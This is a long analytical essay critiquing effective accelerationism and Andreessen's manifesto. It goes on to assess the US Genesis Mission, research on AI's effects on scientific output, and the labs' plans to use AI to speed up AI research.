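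Verdon gave the movement a theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It starts from dissipative adaptation, a process in which matter driven by sunlight or another energy source tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy and give off more heat. Verdon argues that the universe therefore favours futures containing more of such matter, and that life is one result and intelligence a faster form of the same adaptation. He describes companies and states as larger organisms made of people, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whichever of these organisms serves civilisation best. He concludes that people should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process towards its limit, which he calls the technocapital singularity.

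Each of these steps needs its own support, since a weak one can't borrow strength from the physics at the start.

### What Jeremy England showed

Dissipative adaptation comes from the physicist Jeremy England, who began with a narrower problem. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, asked how much heat a living thing must produce in order to copy itself. His answer depends on how hard the copying is to undo. If p is the probability that the whole process runs backwards in the same length of time, then, in suitable units,

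heat given off + rise in internal entropy ≥ ln(1/p)

A rolling billiard ball slows to a stop as its energy slightly warms the cloth. For this to happen in reverse, the atoms of the cloth would have to push together and return the energy. At room temperature, the chance of them returning 0.3 joules is about e to the power of minus 70 billion billion.

England applied the rule to *E. coli*, a bacterium that can divide every 20 minutes. The chemical bonds in its proteins would take about 600 years to break on their own, so a new cell is extremely unlikely to turn back into the nutrients it was made from, and making one must release a lot of heat. The measured amount is less than three times England's minimum. For a self-copying RNA molecule, he estimated a minimum of 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. The same reaction with DNA, which lasts far longer, can't happen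 because it would need 16.

This is a minimum price. Nothing in it rewards an organism for paying more, and England admired the bacterium for wasting so little.

Even the price has limits. A later form of England's result says that the entropy produced in making one copy must be at least ln(g/δ), where g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself and δ the rate at which each turns back into its ingredients. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, extended the formula from one replicator to a population of n and got

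entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g/δ) + ln n

The right-hand side rises without limit as the population grows, while the left-hand side is a fixed property of the replicator, so both can't be true of anything real. Kolchinsky concludes that real replicators don't decay back into their ingredients at a constant rate per individual. A dead bacterium becomes waste through a process separate from the one that made it, so no universal law connects its growth and decay to the heat it gives off.

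### When dissipation loses

Verdon cites a later paper, *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014). It compares two possible futures of a driven system and derives a formula for the logarithm of their relative odds as a sum of four terms. The example below uses invented numbers to compare future A with future B.

| Term | What it measures | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|
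| Internal entropy | How many microscopic arrangements count as this outcome | 0 |
| Reversal | How easily the system could slip back to where it started | −15 |
| Average heat | How much energy the system dissipates on the way | +10 |
| Fluctuations | A deduction for heat that varies from one path to another | 0 |
| Total | | −5 |

Future A dissipates more heat than B, which alone would make it about 22,000 (e^10) times more likely. But A is also behind higher barriers. The reversal term accounts for these barriers, because a barrier that makes a state hard to leave also makes it hard to reach. Including this term makes A about 150 times less likely than B.

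Perunov and colleagues argue for a tendency towards dissipation by holding the first two terms fixed. That is a legitimate way to isolate an effect, but the terms vary in nature. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, explains that in practice a physicist needs the rates of all the relevant reactions to know whether barriers outweigh dissipation, and that anyone who has those rates can predict the outcome without the theory.

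Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, calls the idea "still somewhat controversial" for a related reason. The equations show that a path which absorbs energy is more likely than the same path in reverse, but not that it is more likely than every other path from the same starting point. In one simulation England worked on, the system settled into states that absorbed energy less well than earlier ones. England wrote in 2015 that a driven system sometimes ends up as broken shards instead of a ringing goblet, and that dissipation need not keep rising.

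Extending the argument from a driven system to the universe is even harder to defend. England's theory describes a system, such as a pond in sunlight, that sits in surroundings at a steady temperature while an outside force does work on it. As far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole has no surroundings and no outside force, so it doesn't fit that description.

If the universe did favour entropy, people would matter little, because black holes contain most of its known entropy. In the discussion below *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critic describes a galactic civilisation that diverts one of two small black holes to stop them colliding near an inhabited system. The critic estimates that this would cancel more than three trillion years of the civilisation's own entropy production. That looks too high, since a galactic output of about 10³⁷ watts and two black holes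 of three solar masses each give a figure between 100 and 200 billion years. But even that is around ten times the age of the universe, so a civilisation that wanted to maximise entropy should have let the black holes collide.

### Direction is not speed

Even if the physics had come out as Verdon hoped, we could infer very little from it about the pace of change. The second law of thermodynamics gives the direction of a change but not how long it takes. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature, but it turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to see. Wood can sit in air for centuries until someone lights it. Chemists work out speeds in a separate subject, kinetics, where they depend on barriers and catalysts. In Perunov and colleagues' formula, that information enters through the reversal term, which e/acc leaves out.

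Even if thermodynamics favours civilisations that use a lot of energy, they could arise in fifty years or in fifty million. An accelerationist needs a reason from outside thermodynamics to prefer fifty years.

### Markets, variance and shared risks

The claim that capitalism is a form of intelligence is stronger, because it doesn't really depend on the physics. Prices do carry information that no single person has, as Hayek argued. Verdon adds the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that, roughly, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. If half of an economy's firms grow by 10% a year and half don't grow at all, the average growth rate is 5%, and it rises by a quarter of a percentage point a year as the fast firms make up more of the economy. If the two halves grow at 7% and 3%, the average is the same but rises by only 0.04 points a year. Rules that make everybody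 do the same thing therefore slow improvement.

This is a good argument for letting a thousand firms try a thousand uses of AI, but it assumes that a bad variant harms only itself. That is true of a restaurant that closes because its menu is terrible, but not of a laboratory that leaks a dangerous virus. Fisher's theorem has no term for an experiment that destroys the whole population, which is the case that worries people who want to slow AI.

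Selection also improves only what it selects for. If that is the capture of energy or money, a company can do well by dumping its waste in a river. Verdon writes as if resources flow to whatever is useful to civilisation, but they flow to whatever people with money will pay for. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, think this "blind faith in markets" is the most worrying part of e/acc, worse than its faith in technology. They are economists who oppose growth as a goal in rich countries, so they would reject much else in the movement, but prices leave out harms such as pollution whether or not one shares that view.

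### From "is" to "ought"

The last step turns a fact about what the universe tends to do into an instruction. Left to nature, a large share of children died before their fifth birthday, and few people regret preventing those deaths. A reader of Verdon's notes made the same point with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will fertilise younger things.

Anyone who speaks of a will of the universe faces a dilemma. A tendency as strong as gravity needs no supporters, but if it is weak enough to need them, people can resist it and want to know why they shouldn't.

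A more modest version avoids the problem. Verdon argues that intelligence and consciousness will last longer if they spread to more places and find more energy. This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on already valuing intelligence and consciousness. It also supports care as much as speed, since a civilisation that destroys itself by moving too fast cannot spread.

Another problem for most of Verdon's followers is that he says e/acc gives no special priority to biological life, and he expects intelligence to move into machines. He isn't worried that the machines might be intelligent but feel nothing, because he thinks competition would favour conscious ones, though he gives no evidence for this. If he is wrong, the process he wants to help could end with a galaxy full of active machines and no conscious beings.

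### The best case for letting go

E/acc makes a much stronger case against the alternative, regulation. Verdon argues that regulators use simple models of a complex society. Information gets lost before it reaches them, and their rules change what they are trying to measure. The effects of a mistake or a bribe at the top spread everywhere. Worst of all, regulators tend to make society more uniform so that they can manage it, which removes the variety that would have helped it adapt when conditions changed.

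This is a strong objection to planning an economy in detail, as the history of Soviet agriculture shows, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. It works less well against setting limits. An aviation authority can't design the best aeroplane, but it can require that engines survive a bird strike, which takes far less knowledge. There are also options between central command and the free market. The chip industry's roadmaps, for example, gave hundreds of companies a common schedule without telling any of them what to build.

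The same ignorance is also a reason to worry about going as fast as possible. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) rejects the reply that a superintelligence would calculate its own safety margins. Margins are based on past experience, and in a tightly connected world the next shock may lie outside it, so a civilisation that always runs near its limits is fragile however clever it is. The paper also considers stagnation fatal. If nobody can foresee what an intervention in a complex system will do, nobody can foresee what a sudden flood of new technology will do. Verdon's argument requires the first claim to be true and the second to be false, but his only reason for treating them differently is confidence in adaptation.

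### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and then the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought these ideas to a much larger public in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). In it, he lists Beff Jezos, Nick Land and Ray Kurzweil among his "patron saints". He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and says its purpose is to ensure that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns comes true.

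On its face that is odd, because a real law would not need a manifesto to make it come true.

The definition makes sense if the law is conditional, meaning that returns will accelerate if people keep investing and building. Kurzweil's model allows this reading, because its rising growth rate comes from rising spending on computers, which people can cut. Most of Andreessen's text fits it too. He blames regulation and fear for stopping nuclear power, which would be impossible if technological progress were unstoppable. He ends with the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is open and that people are responsible for it. He also says that people are and always will be the masters of technology. This contradicts Nick Land, whom the manifesto lists as a patron saint and who called people technology's temporary host.

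Other passages suggest that acceleration will continue whatever people do. Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and says that the machine never ends, and that it has been spiralling upwards for centuries in spite of Communists and Luddites. These lines are encouraging, but they make the call to action unnecessary. The conditional reading is better, but a conditional law can't be evidence that acceleration is coming, and it gives a government no reason to think that slowing a technology is futile.

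Noah Smith, an economist and popular blogger who mostly liked the manifesto, draws the distinction that Andreessen needed. *Thoughts on techno-optimism* separates passive optimism, the belief that things will go well whatever people do, from active optimism, the belief that they will go well only if people do the right things. Smith applies this distinction both to whether much is left to invent and to whether inventions will make life better. Someone can be passive about one and active about the other, thinking, for instance, that new weapons are bound to come but that only good policy will keep them from making life worse.

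Smith is an active optimist about both, and this leads him to a different list of enemies from Andreessen's, which includes statism, bureaucracy and monopoly. Andreessen says that inventors capture only about 2% of the value of what they create and that the rest goes to society, so innovation is a kind of philanthropy. Smith sees this as a problem, because it means that markets on their own will produce too little innovation. If a project costs $10 million and would be worth $100 million to the public, its inventor would get back only $2 million and would sensibly do something else. Somebody has to pay for the innovation that markets don't produce. In practice that has often meant governments, which paid for the Manhattan Project and the beginnings of the internet, or monopolies rich enough to fund research they couldn't fully profit from, such as the telephone company behind Bell Labs.

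Andreessen partly admits this when he praises President Nixon's 1973 plan for a thousand nuclear power stations by 2000, which would have been one of the largest government programmes in American history.

### Does slowing AI cost lives?

Andreessen's most quoted claim is that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". The first part could well be true, because if AI finds a cure a year later than it might have, people the cure could have saved will die in that year.

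But the objection to Yudkowsky's argument from daily deaths applies here too, since a delay that makes a catastrophe less likely can save more lives than are lost by waiting. Even if faster AI would prevent five million deaths a year, a one-year delay would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.06 percentage points. People should agree with Andreessen if they think the risk is zero or that a year's delay wouldn't reduce it, but not if they think the risk is even a few per cent and that an extra year of safety work might remove a small part of it. The two sides disagree about those probabilities, and calling one side murderers doesn't help to estimate them.

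The claim is also too broad, because a rule that delays the most capable general models need not delay a program that reads X-rays. And failing to create a benefit isn't usually called murder. By that standard, backing a games company instead of a drug company could count as murder too.

Andreessen says his philosophy is material, not political, and that he is not a utopian. Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and the manifesto supports Meyer's view. Its list of enemies, which includes socialism, "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle, is a political programme.

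Andreessen wants everyone in the world to use as much energy as Americans do, and then a thousand times more. Americans use about 9 kilowatts each. A thousand times that for everyone in the world is about 75,000 terawatts, more than half of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Nearly all of it would end up as heat, warming the planet by something like 30°C even if every power station ran on clean fusion. Most of the energy might be used in space, where he hopes people will settle, but a plan to drive energy "to infinity" should mention this limit.

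### Power in Washington

For a while the movement got much of what it wanted. Andreessen and other technology investors backed Donald Trump in 2024, and people close to them took jobs in his second administration. Tech Policy Press' *Trump 2.0 runs on tech accelerationism* traces the administration's accelerationism back to Land and to Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who had proposed getting rid of all government employees. The philosophy's influence is hard to separate from that of the money, since investors in AI would have opposed AI regulation even without the philosophy.

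404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that the bargain failed. The clearest defeat came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal, backed by the industry's allies, that would have stopped American states from regulating AI and put no federal rules in place of theirs.

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI and wants the technology to succeed, was pessimistic about the strategy in his April 2026 essay *Failing the Future*. The essay describes Leading the Future, a political fund that copied the methods of the cryptocurrency industry, whose donors had frightened the rest of Congress by spending heavily against a few hostile candidates. The fund chose to make an example of Alex Bores, a New York politician running for Congress who was responsible for a fairly moderate AI safety law. The attacks made him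 better known and brought him supporters and money. Leicht thought this had ruined the plan whether or not Bores won, because a defeat frightens other politicians only if everyone agrees on its cause, and a loss by Bores could always be explained another way.

He also thinks that delay is a poor goal for people who like technology. He expects politicians to regulate AI eventually, probably after an accident or bad polls, and to adopt whatever proposals are ready. People who have spent years arguing against any rules won't have proposals to offer. He wants accelerationists to support some real legislation early, so that moderate candidates have something to defend in 2028 when populists in both parties call for a halt. That spring, OpenAI had published proposals for adapting society to rapid AI progress. He saw them as a possible first step, though he suspected they might be for show.

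Events over the next few months supported both sides. In May, a handful of tech billionaires talked Trump out of signing an AI executive order they disliked (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* (Mehta and Williams) argued that the mild order he did issue on AI and cybersecurity showed that accelerationists were still in charge. Yet in June the same government took Anthropic's best models off the market, the kind of intervention e/acc opposes. Accelerationists evidently still had influence with the president, but it depended on personal access to him and could end quickly, and they had not persuaded his officials that the state should leave AI alone.

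They were also losing the public. Kahn notes that much of Trump's own movement favours regulating AI. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) urged candidates of either party to campaign against AI's harms and the "industry capture" it saw in Trump's policy. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* objects that e/acc presents a choice made by a few people as a necessity for everyone. A researcher interviewed by Studio Dirt called e/acc's sense of inevitability "ahistorical". That criticism applies more to Verdon's appeals to the universe than to Andreessen, at least when Andreessen acknowledges that the future is open.

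By late 2026 few people still used the label, partly because its main demand had become ordinary business. Saying that everyone should build AI as fast as possible was a bold position in 2022, but four years later several of the world's largest companies were doing it. Once the technology was everywhere, its supporters also had to answer for job losses and electricity bills, and a slogan about the stars did little to address those concerns.

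Andreessen's remaining argument is the race with China, since he believes that democracies that fall behind in technology lose to their autocratic rivals. Chinese officials want their country to lead, but in November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion, the "intelligence takeoff" Andreessen looks forward to, could threaten human survival. One essay doesn't mean that Beijing will slow down, but it weakens the claim that China would never discuss doing so.

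## The Genesis Mission and the attempt to speed up science by government programme

If markets pay for too little research, as Noah Smith argues, governments have a reason to advance technology themselves. The most ambitious current attempt is the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, and the US Department of Energy (DOE) leads it. The DOE announced the same day that it aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (*Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation*, 2025).

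The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), contains no such number. It compares the urgency of the effort to that of the Manhattan Project and deals mostly with building a shared research system, the American Science and Security Platform. The platform is meant to connect federal scientific data, supercomputers, AI models and agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps), and laboratories where robots do the experiments.

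These would work together in a loop. To find a new alloy for a reactor, for example, a model trained on decades of measurements would propose thousands of recipes, and supercomputer simulations would eliminate most of them. An agent would then pick a few dozen for a robot to make and test, and the results would be added to the data for the next round. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*, a briefing from a Washington think tank, describes a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, more than a doctoral student would typically run in four years.

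The data may be the hardest part to arrange. DOE's laboratories use separate networks, universities keep much of the data their researchers collect at DOE facilities, and legal limits and security rules make it hard for federal agencies to share even basic datasets. Connecting these sources requires agreements and trust, which CSIS points out an executive order cannot create.

### The first year

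The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 240 days to review which laboratories could run experiments under AI direction. He had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge.

The Department of Energy (DOE) published a list of 26 challenges on 12 February (Zhang, 2026). In July it chose its first 278 projects and promised the winners access to the platform, including AI agents, commercial models and supercomputer time. Universities lead 168 of the projects and national laboratories 87 (DOE, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). DOE had received more than 5,000 applications, so fewer than 6% succeeded.

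The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports 12 larger awards in October, worth $159 million, which brought the first year's total to 297 projects. One team will build a detailed simulation of an experimental fusion reactor. Another will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold so that AI models can learn from it. The department had also signed agreements with at least 24 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan. But a research project that started in the summer could hardly have shown by December whether it was speeding up science.

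The Genesis Mission's funding is small relative to its goal. Federal agencies have pledged more than $5 billion, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026). Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who runs the mission, applies the goal of doubling R&D productivity to the whole American research system, which he puts at a trillion dollars a year in Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). The pledge is about half a per cent of one year's spending. It could still have a large effect, but only if many researchers it doesn't fund also adopt the mission's methods.

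Much of the money isn't new, either. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis from another think tank, IFP, counts $320 million in awards for the platform and $294 million for work on the challenges by mid-2026, mostly from DOE's regular budget. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new DOE office to support the mission, but a House subcommittee left it out of its spending bill.

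Redirecting existing funds leaves less money for other research. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Deborah Ross, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration had proposed a 7% cut to DOE's Office of Science while launching the mission. The office's budget is about $8 billion, so the cut would be some $560 million, nearly as much as the two sums IFP counted. In an interview for Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. He had already told Axios, in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), that Congress must spend more on research and write the mission into law for the effort to last.

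### Twice as much of what?

The chip industry's roadmaps set a target size for memory cells each year, so anyone could check whether manufacturers had met it. Scientific productivity has no comparable measure. Gil has spoken of doubling the productivity of the research system and, in Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), of doubling the productivity of research spending. These can differ once machines do part of the work. If 100 scientists with AI achieve what 200 achieved before, output per scientist has doubled, but output per dollar hasn't changed if the computing costs as much as the other 100 scientists did.

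DOE put the question to more than 400 university leaders and research funders in February 2026. The Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026) reports a strong consensus that counts of papers and citations are poor measures. The participants preferred "impact", which they admitted was slow to appear and hard to quantify. (The executive order nevertheless lists publications among the results that the energy secretary must report each year.)

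| Possible measure | What a doubling by 2035 would mean | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per researcher | Twice as many papers | AI makes papers cheap to write |
| Time from discovery to use | About 10 years instead of 20 | Discoveries of 2035 would reach users in 2045 |
| Economic growth per unit of research effort | Twice the growth from the same effort | Long delays, and a falling trend |
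| Progress on particular challenges | For example, new nuclear plants in half the time | Covers a small part of American research |

The economic measure is the most meaningful one, and by that measure the goal looks very hard. Research productivity in this sense has been falling by about 5.3% a year in the United States. If that continued for ten more years, productivity would fall to 59% of its present level, so to double today's level by then, Genesis would have to raise it to 3.4 times what it would otherwise be. The economic data would also arrive too late to judge the programme. Participants at the summit estimated that a discovery takes about 20 years to have its effect, so much of the benefit from a discovery made in 2030 would appear around 2050.

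Some of the individual challenges are much easier to judge. DOE wants to deliver nuclear plants at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. Gil has promised quantum computers that aren't prone to error by 2028 and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s. IFP wants DOE to choose a handful of goals like these, noting that the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26. That advice seems right for a programme of this size, although DOE could meet several such targets without coming close to doubling American science.

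*The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) launched an initiative in metascience, the study of how research works, to support the doubling goal. The initiative could produce a proper test of DOE's support. Many of the thousands of rejected applications must have closely resembled the weakest winners, and following both groups for several years would show roughly what the support had added. Without such a comparison, DOE could easily take credit for gains that scientists would have made anyway with commercial AI.

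The Soviet Union tried a broader version of acceleration by decree in 1985, when its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a policy of *uskoreniye*, or "acceleration". It aimed to nearly double national income by 2000, which required growth of about 4.7% a year, and to more than double labour productivity. The government greatly increased investment in machine-building, expecting new machines to modernise all other industries. But it told factories to re-equip, improve quality and raise output all at once. Re-equipping a factory interrupts production, and managers whose bonuses depended on meeting the current plan had little reason to risk it. When state inspectors started rejecting shoddy goods in 1987, many factories missed their output targets. Oil prices had meanwhile collapsed, and an anti-alcohol campaign had cost the state much of its tax revenue from drink, so the investment widened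 the budget deficit. By 1987 Gorbachev was turning to deeper reforms, and by 1990 the economy was shrinking. The parallel with Genesis is limited because Genesis sets no production quotas, but a university that earns credit for papers has the same incentive as a Soviet factory to produce whatever the authorities count.

### More papers about fewer things

Scientists have used AI long enough for researchers to study its effect on scientific output. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that had used AI from their titles and abstracts, and checked its classifications against those of experts. The model identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

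Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't and received 4.84 times more citations. They began leading research projects after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 for those who didn't use AI. Their teams were smaller, mainly because they included fewer junior scientists (an average of 2.0, compared with 2.9).

To measure the breadth of research, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared how widely the points were spread in equal-sized batches of AI papers and other papers. The median spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. AI papers clustered in topics with plentiful data, and a topic's funding priority explained almost none of the pattern.

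The figures for individual output probably overstate AI's effect, because people who write more papers have more chances to use it. Suppose AI had no effect on output, and every paper had the same small chance of using it. Somebody who writes 11 papers would then be about 11 times as likely to use AI at least once as somebody who writes one. If nine scientists write one paper each and a tenth writes 11, the average is two papers. Among those who have used AI at least once, the expected average would be about 6.5, more than three times as high. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, so this kind of selection doesn't explain all of it, though it probably still explains some.

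The result about breadth has a different limitation. It compares AI papers with other papers, and adding a narrow group of papers to a broad one doesn't make the whole narrower. Science as a whole narrows only if AI draws researchers away from subjects they would otherwise have studied. The rewards in citations and promotion make that quite likely, but the 4.63% figure doesn't measure it.

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion from over a million papers. They scored each paper's creativity by combining its novelty with its citations, and found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth. Papers that applied existing AI tools tended to combine known ideas in unusual ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem were more likely to introduce new concepts.

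Both studies could be right, since each paper may make an unusual combination while relying on the same datasets as the others. The creativity score also depends on citations, which AI papers may have attracted partly because AI was fashionable. Ding and colleagues themselves mention evidence that AI-assisted proposals to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, are more likely to be funded but less distinctive.

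In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that more papers can even mean less progress. The number of papers has grown exponentially for decades, but by many attempted measures, progress has stayed level or slowed. They suggest that if the supply of papers isn't what holds science back, increasing it is like adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the toll booth.

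An example with invented numbers shows how the extra papers could do harm. A field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 50 are important, and each scientist has time to read 100. A scientist who picks papers at random reads five important ones on average. If AI triples the number of papers but raises the number of important ones only to 75, that average falls to two and a half. The real loss would be smaller, because people don't read at random and AI can help them search, but there would still be some loss as long as recognising an important paper took expert attention.

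Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about errors. A common one is leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the data a model learns from, so the model seems to predict better than it does. They have gathered evidence of such mistakes affecting more than 600 papers in 30 fields. In research on predicting civil wars, for example, the apparent advantage of complicated models over simple statistics disappeared once they corrected the leakage. They also point out that accurate prediction can postpone understanding. Astronomers who believed the Sun went round the Earth kept improving their predictions by adding more circles to the planets' paths, and AI would have helped them continue.

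This is a convincing account of how AI could waste scientists' time. Whether AI wastes more time than it saves depends on how easily people in a field can tell good results from bad ones, which varies enormously between fields.

### Why mathematics went first

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. The model had worked from a list of about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

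This was clearly progress as well as production, since mathematicians had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. Hao and colleagues' results don't contradict it, because their study excluded mathematics and computer science. Most of the AI they counted was also an older kind that finds patterns in large datasets. Researchers using a model that can start from the statement of a problem have less reason to stay in fields where data are plentiful. They may instead favour questions that somebody has already stated precisely.

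Mathematics has the advantage that a computer can check many of its results. About 45% of the October manuscripts came with proofs in a form that software can verify, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a program that tests every step of a proof against strict logical rules. Developers can also use such checks to train a model, by having it attempt many problems and reinforcing the attempts that pass.

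Cheap checking makes a low success rate tolerable. If an attempt costs g to produce and c to check, and a fraction p of attempts succeed, then

average cost of one success = (g + c) / p

OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of its problems, so it needed roughly 11 attempts for each success. If each check costs $10, checking costs about $110 per success. If each check requires a million-dollar experiment, checking costs about $11 million per success. Lowering g, the cost of generating an attempt, therefore makes little difference in fields where c, the cost of checking one, is much larger.

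Even in mathematics, people still have to check results. Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, but someone must check that the statement expresses the intended problem. The other 55% of the manuscripts, about 400, had no Lean code and needed human readers, which is the kind of queue that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

Time similarly limits research in the physical world. If AI can do a share s of the work k times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project goes 1/(1 − s + s/k) times as fast.

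| Share of the time that AI can shorten | Speed-up if AI does that share 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Much of mathematics belongs near the bottom of this table, while a drug that needs years of patient trials belongs near the top, where even instantaneous thinking would fall well short of a doubling. When DOE asked participants at its summit what would limit research if AI worked perfectly, they named experiments, making materials, clinical trials and people's judgement about which questions to ask.

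AI can partly get round these limits by choosing better experiments. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If AI helped companies pick candidates so well that two in ten succeeded, the number of new drugs would double without any trial finishing sooner. Laboratories can also run more experiments side by side, as the robot with its 688 experiments did. DOE is supporting this with four new testbeds for robotic laboratories. They share $30 million over three years, less than a fifth of what DOE awarded to the 12 larger projects announced the same day.

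AlphaFold, the best-known success of AI outside mathematics, also depended on earlier experiments. The Google DeepMind model, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures that scientists had measured over decades. The collection began at Brookhaven, a DOE laboratory. Fields without a comparable collection will have to build one before AI can do as much for them, and a company has little reason to pay for data that its competitors can use for free. Funding such collections is a much better use of public money than trying to match the AI industry's computing power, on which companies have spent over $100 billion, according to IFP.

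The government could also speed up research by funding it sooner. Researchers can wait one to two years for funding, according to participants at DOE's summit. If a three-year project waits 18 months for its money, cutting the wait to three months would shorten the whole process from four and a half years to three and a quarter. That would make it about 1.4 times as fast, the same gain as using AI to do 30% of the work ten times as fast.

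## Using AI to speed up AI research

Researchers in most sciences have to wait for reactors, reagents or patients, but AI researchers work largely on computers, and the models they build can help with the research. A better model can therefore help build a still better one. I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 as something a future machine might start. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan for it, with target dates and progress reports.

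### Good's loop with a timetable

To improve a model, researchers decide what to try, design the change, write the code, run an experiment, study the result, and add the changes that work to the next large training run. An AI that does any of these steps faster or better speeds up the development of its successor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites an early example in which AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, discovered algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

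The laboratories hope such small gains will lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops its successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes rapid progress in the skills this requires. In 2024 the best systems could rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results about 20% of the time. Fifteen months later they could do so nearly every time.

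Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already declared the process under way in June 2025, in *The Gentle Singularity*: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). Kurzweil had used the same image for the singularity. Altman's forecast combines several loops, as *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* explains. AI improves research, which produces better AI and better robots, and the robots build the infrastructure for more powerful AI. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complained that Altman's essay tries to persuade people that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't. The event horizon is also a doubtful image, because nothing that crosses one can turn back, whereas OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after a security incident.

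Altman gave dates for the plan in a livestream in autumn 2025, as Bellan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. OpenAI wanted an AI with the skills of a research intern by September 2026 and a full researcher by 2028. On 6 September 2026 it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal, and it now gives March 2028 as the date for the second.

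Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI judged itself by its own definition and measurements. Much of the evidence concerns how heavily researchers use AI agents. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on them, and the agents together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Success rates on researchers' tasks had also risen since January, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

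OpenAI probably met its goal of building an intern, which it defined as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". The definition sets no success rate, so an agent that often needs human intervention can qualify. The researcher due in 2028 will need other skills, above all judging what is worth trying. OpenAI found that high-level planning still made up a minimal share of its agents' output. The company also says it doesn't yet know how to get all the way to recursive self-improvement safely.

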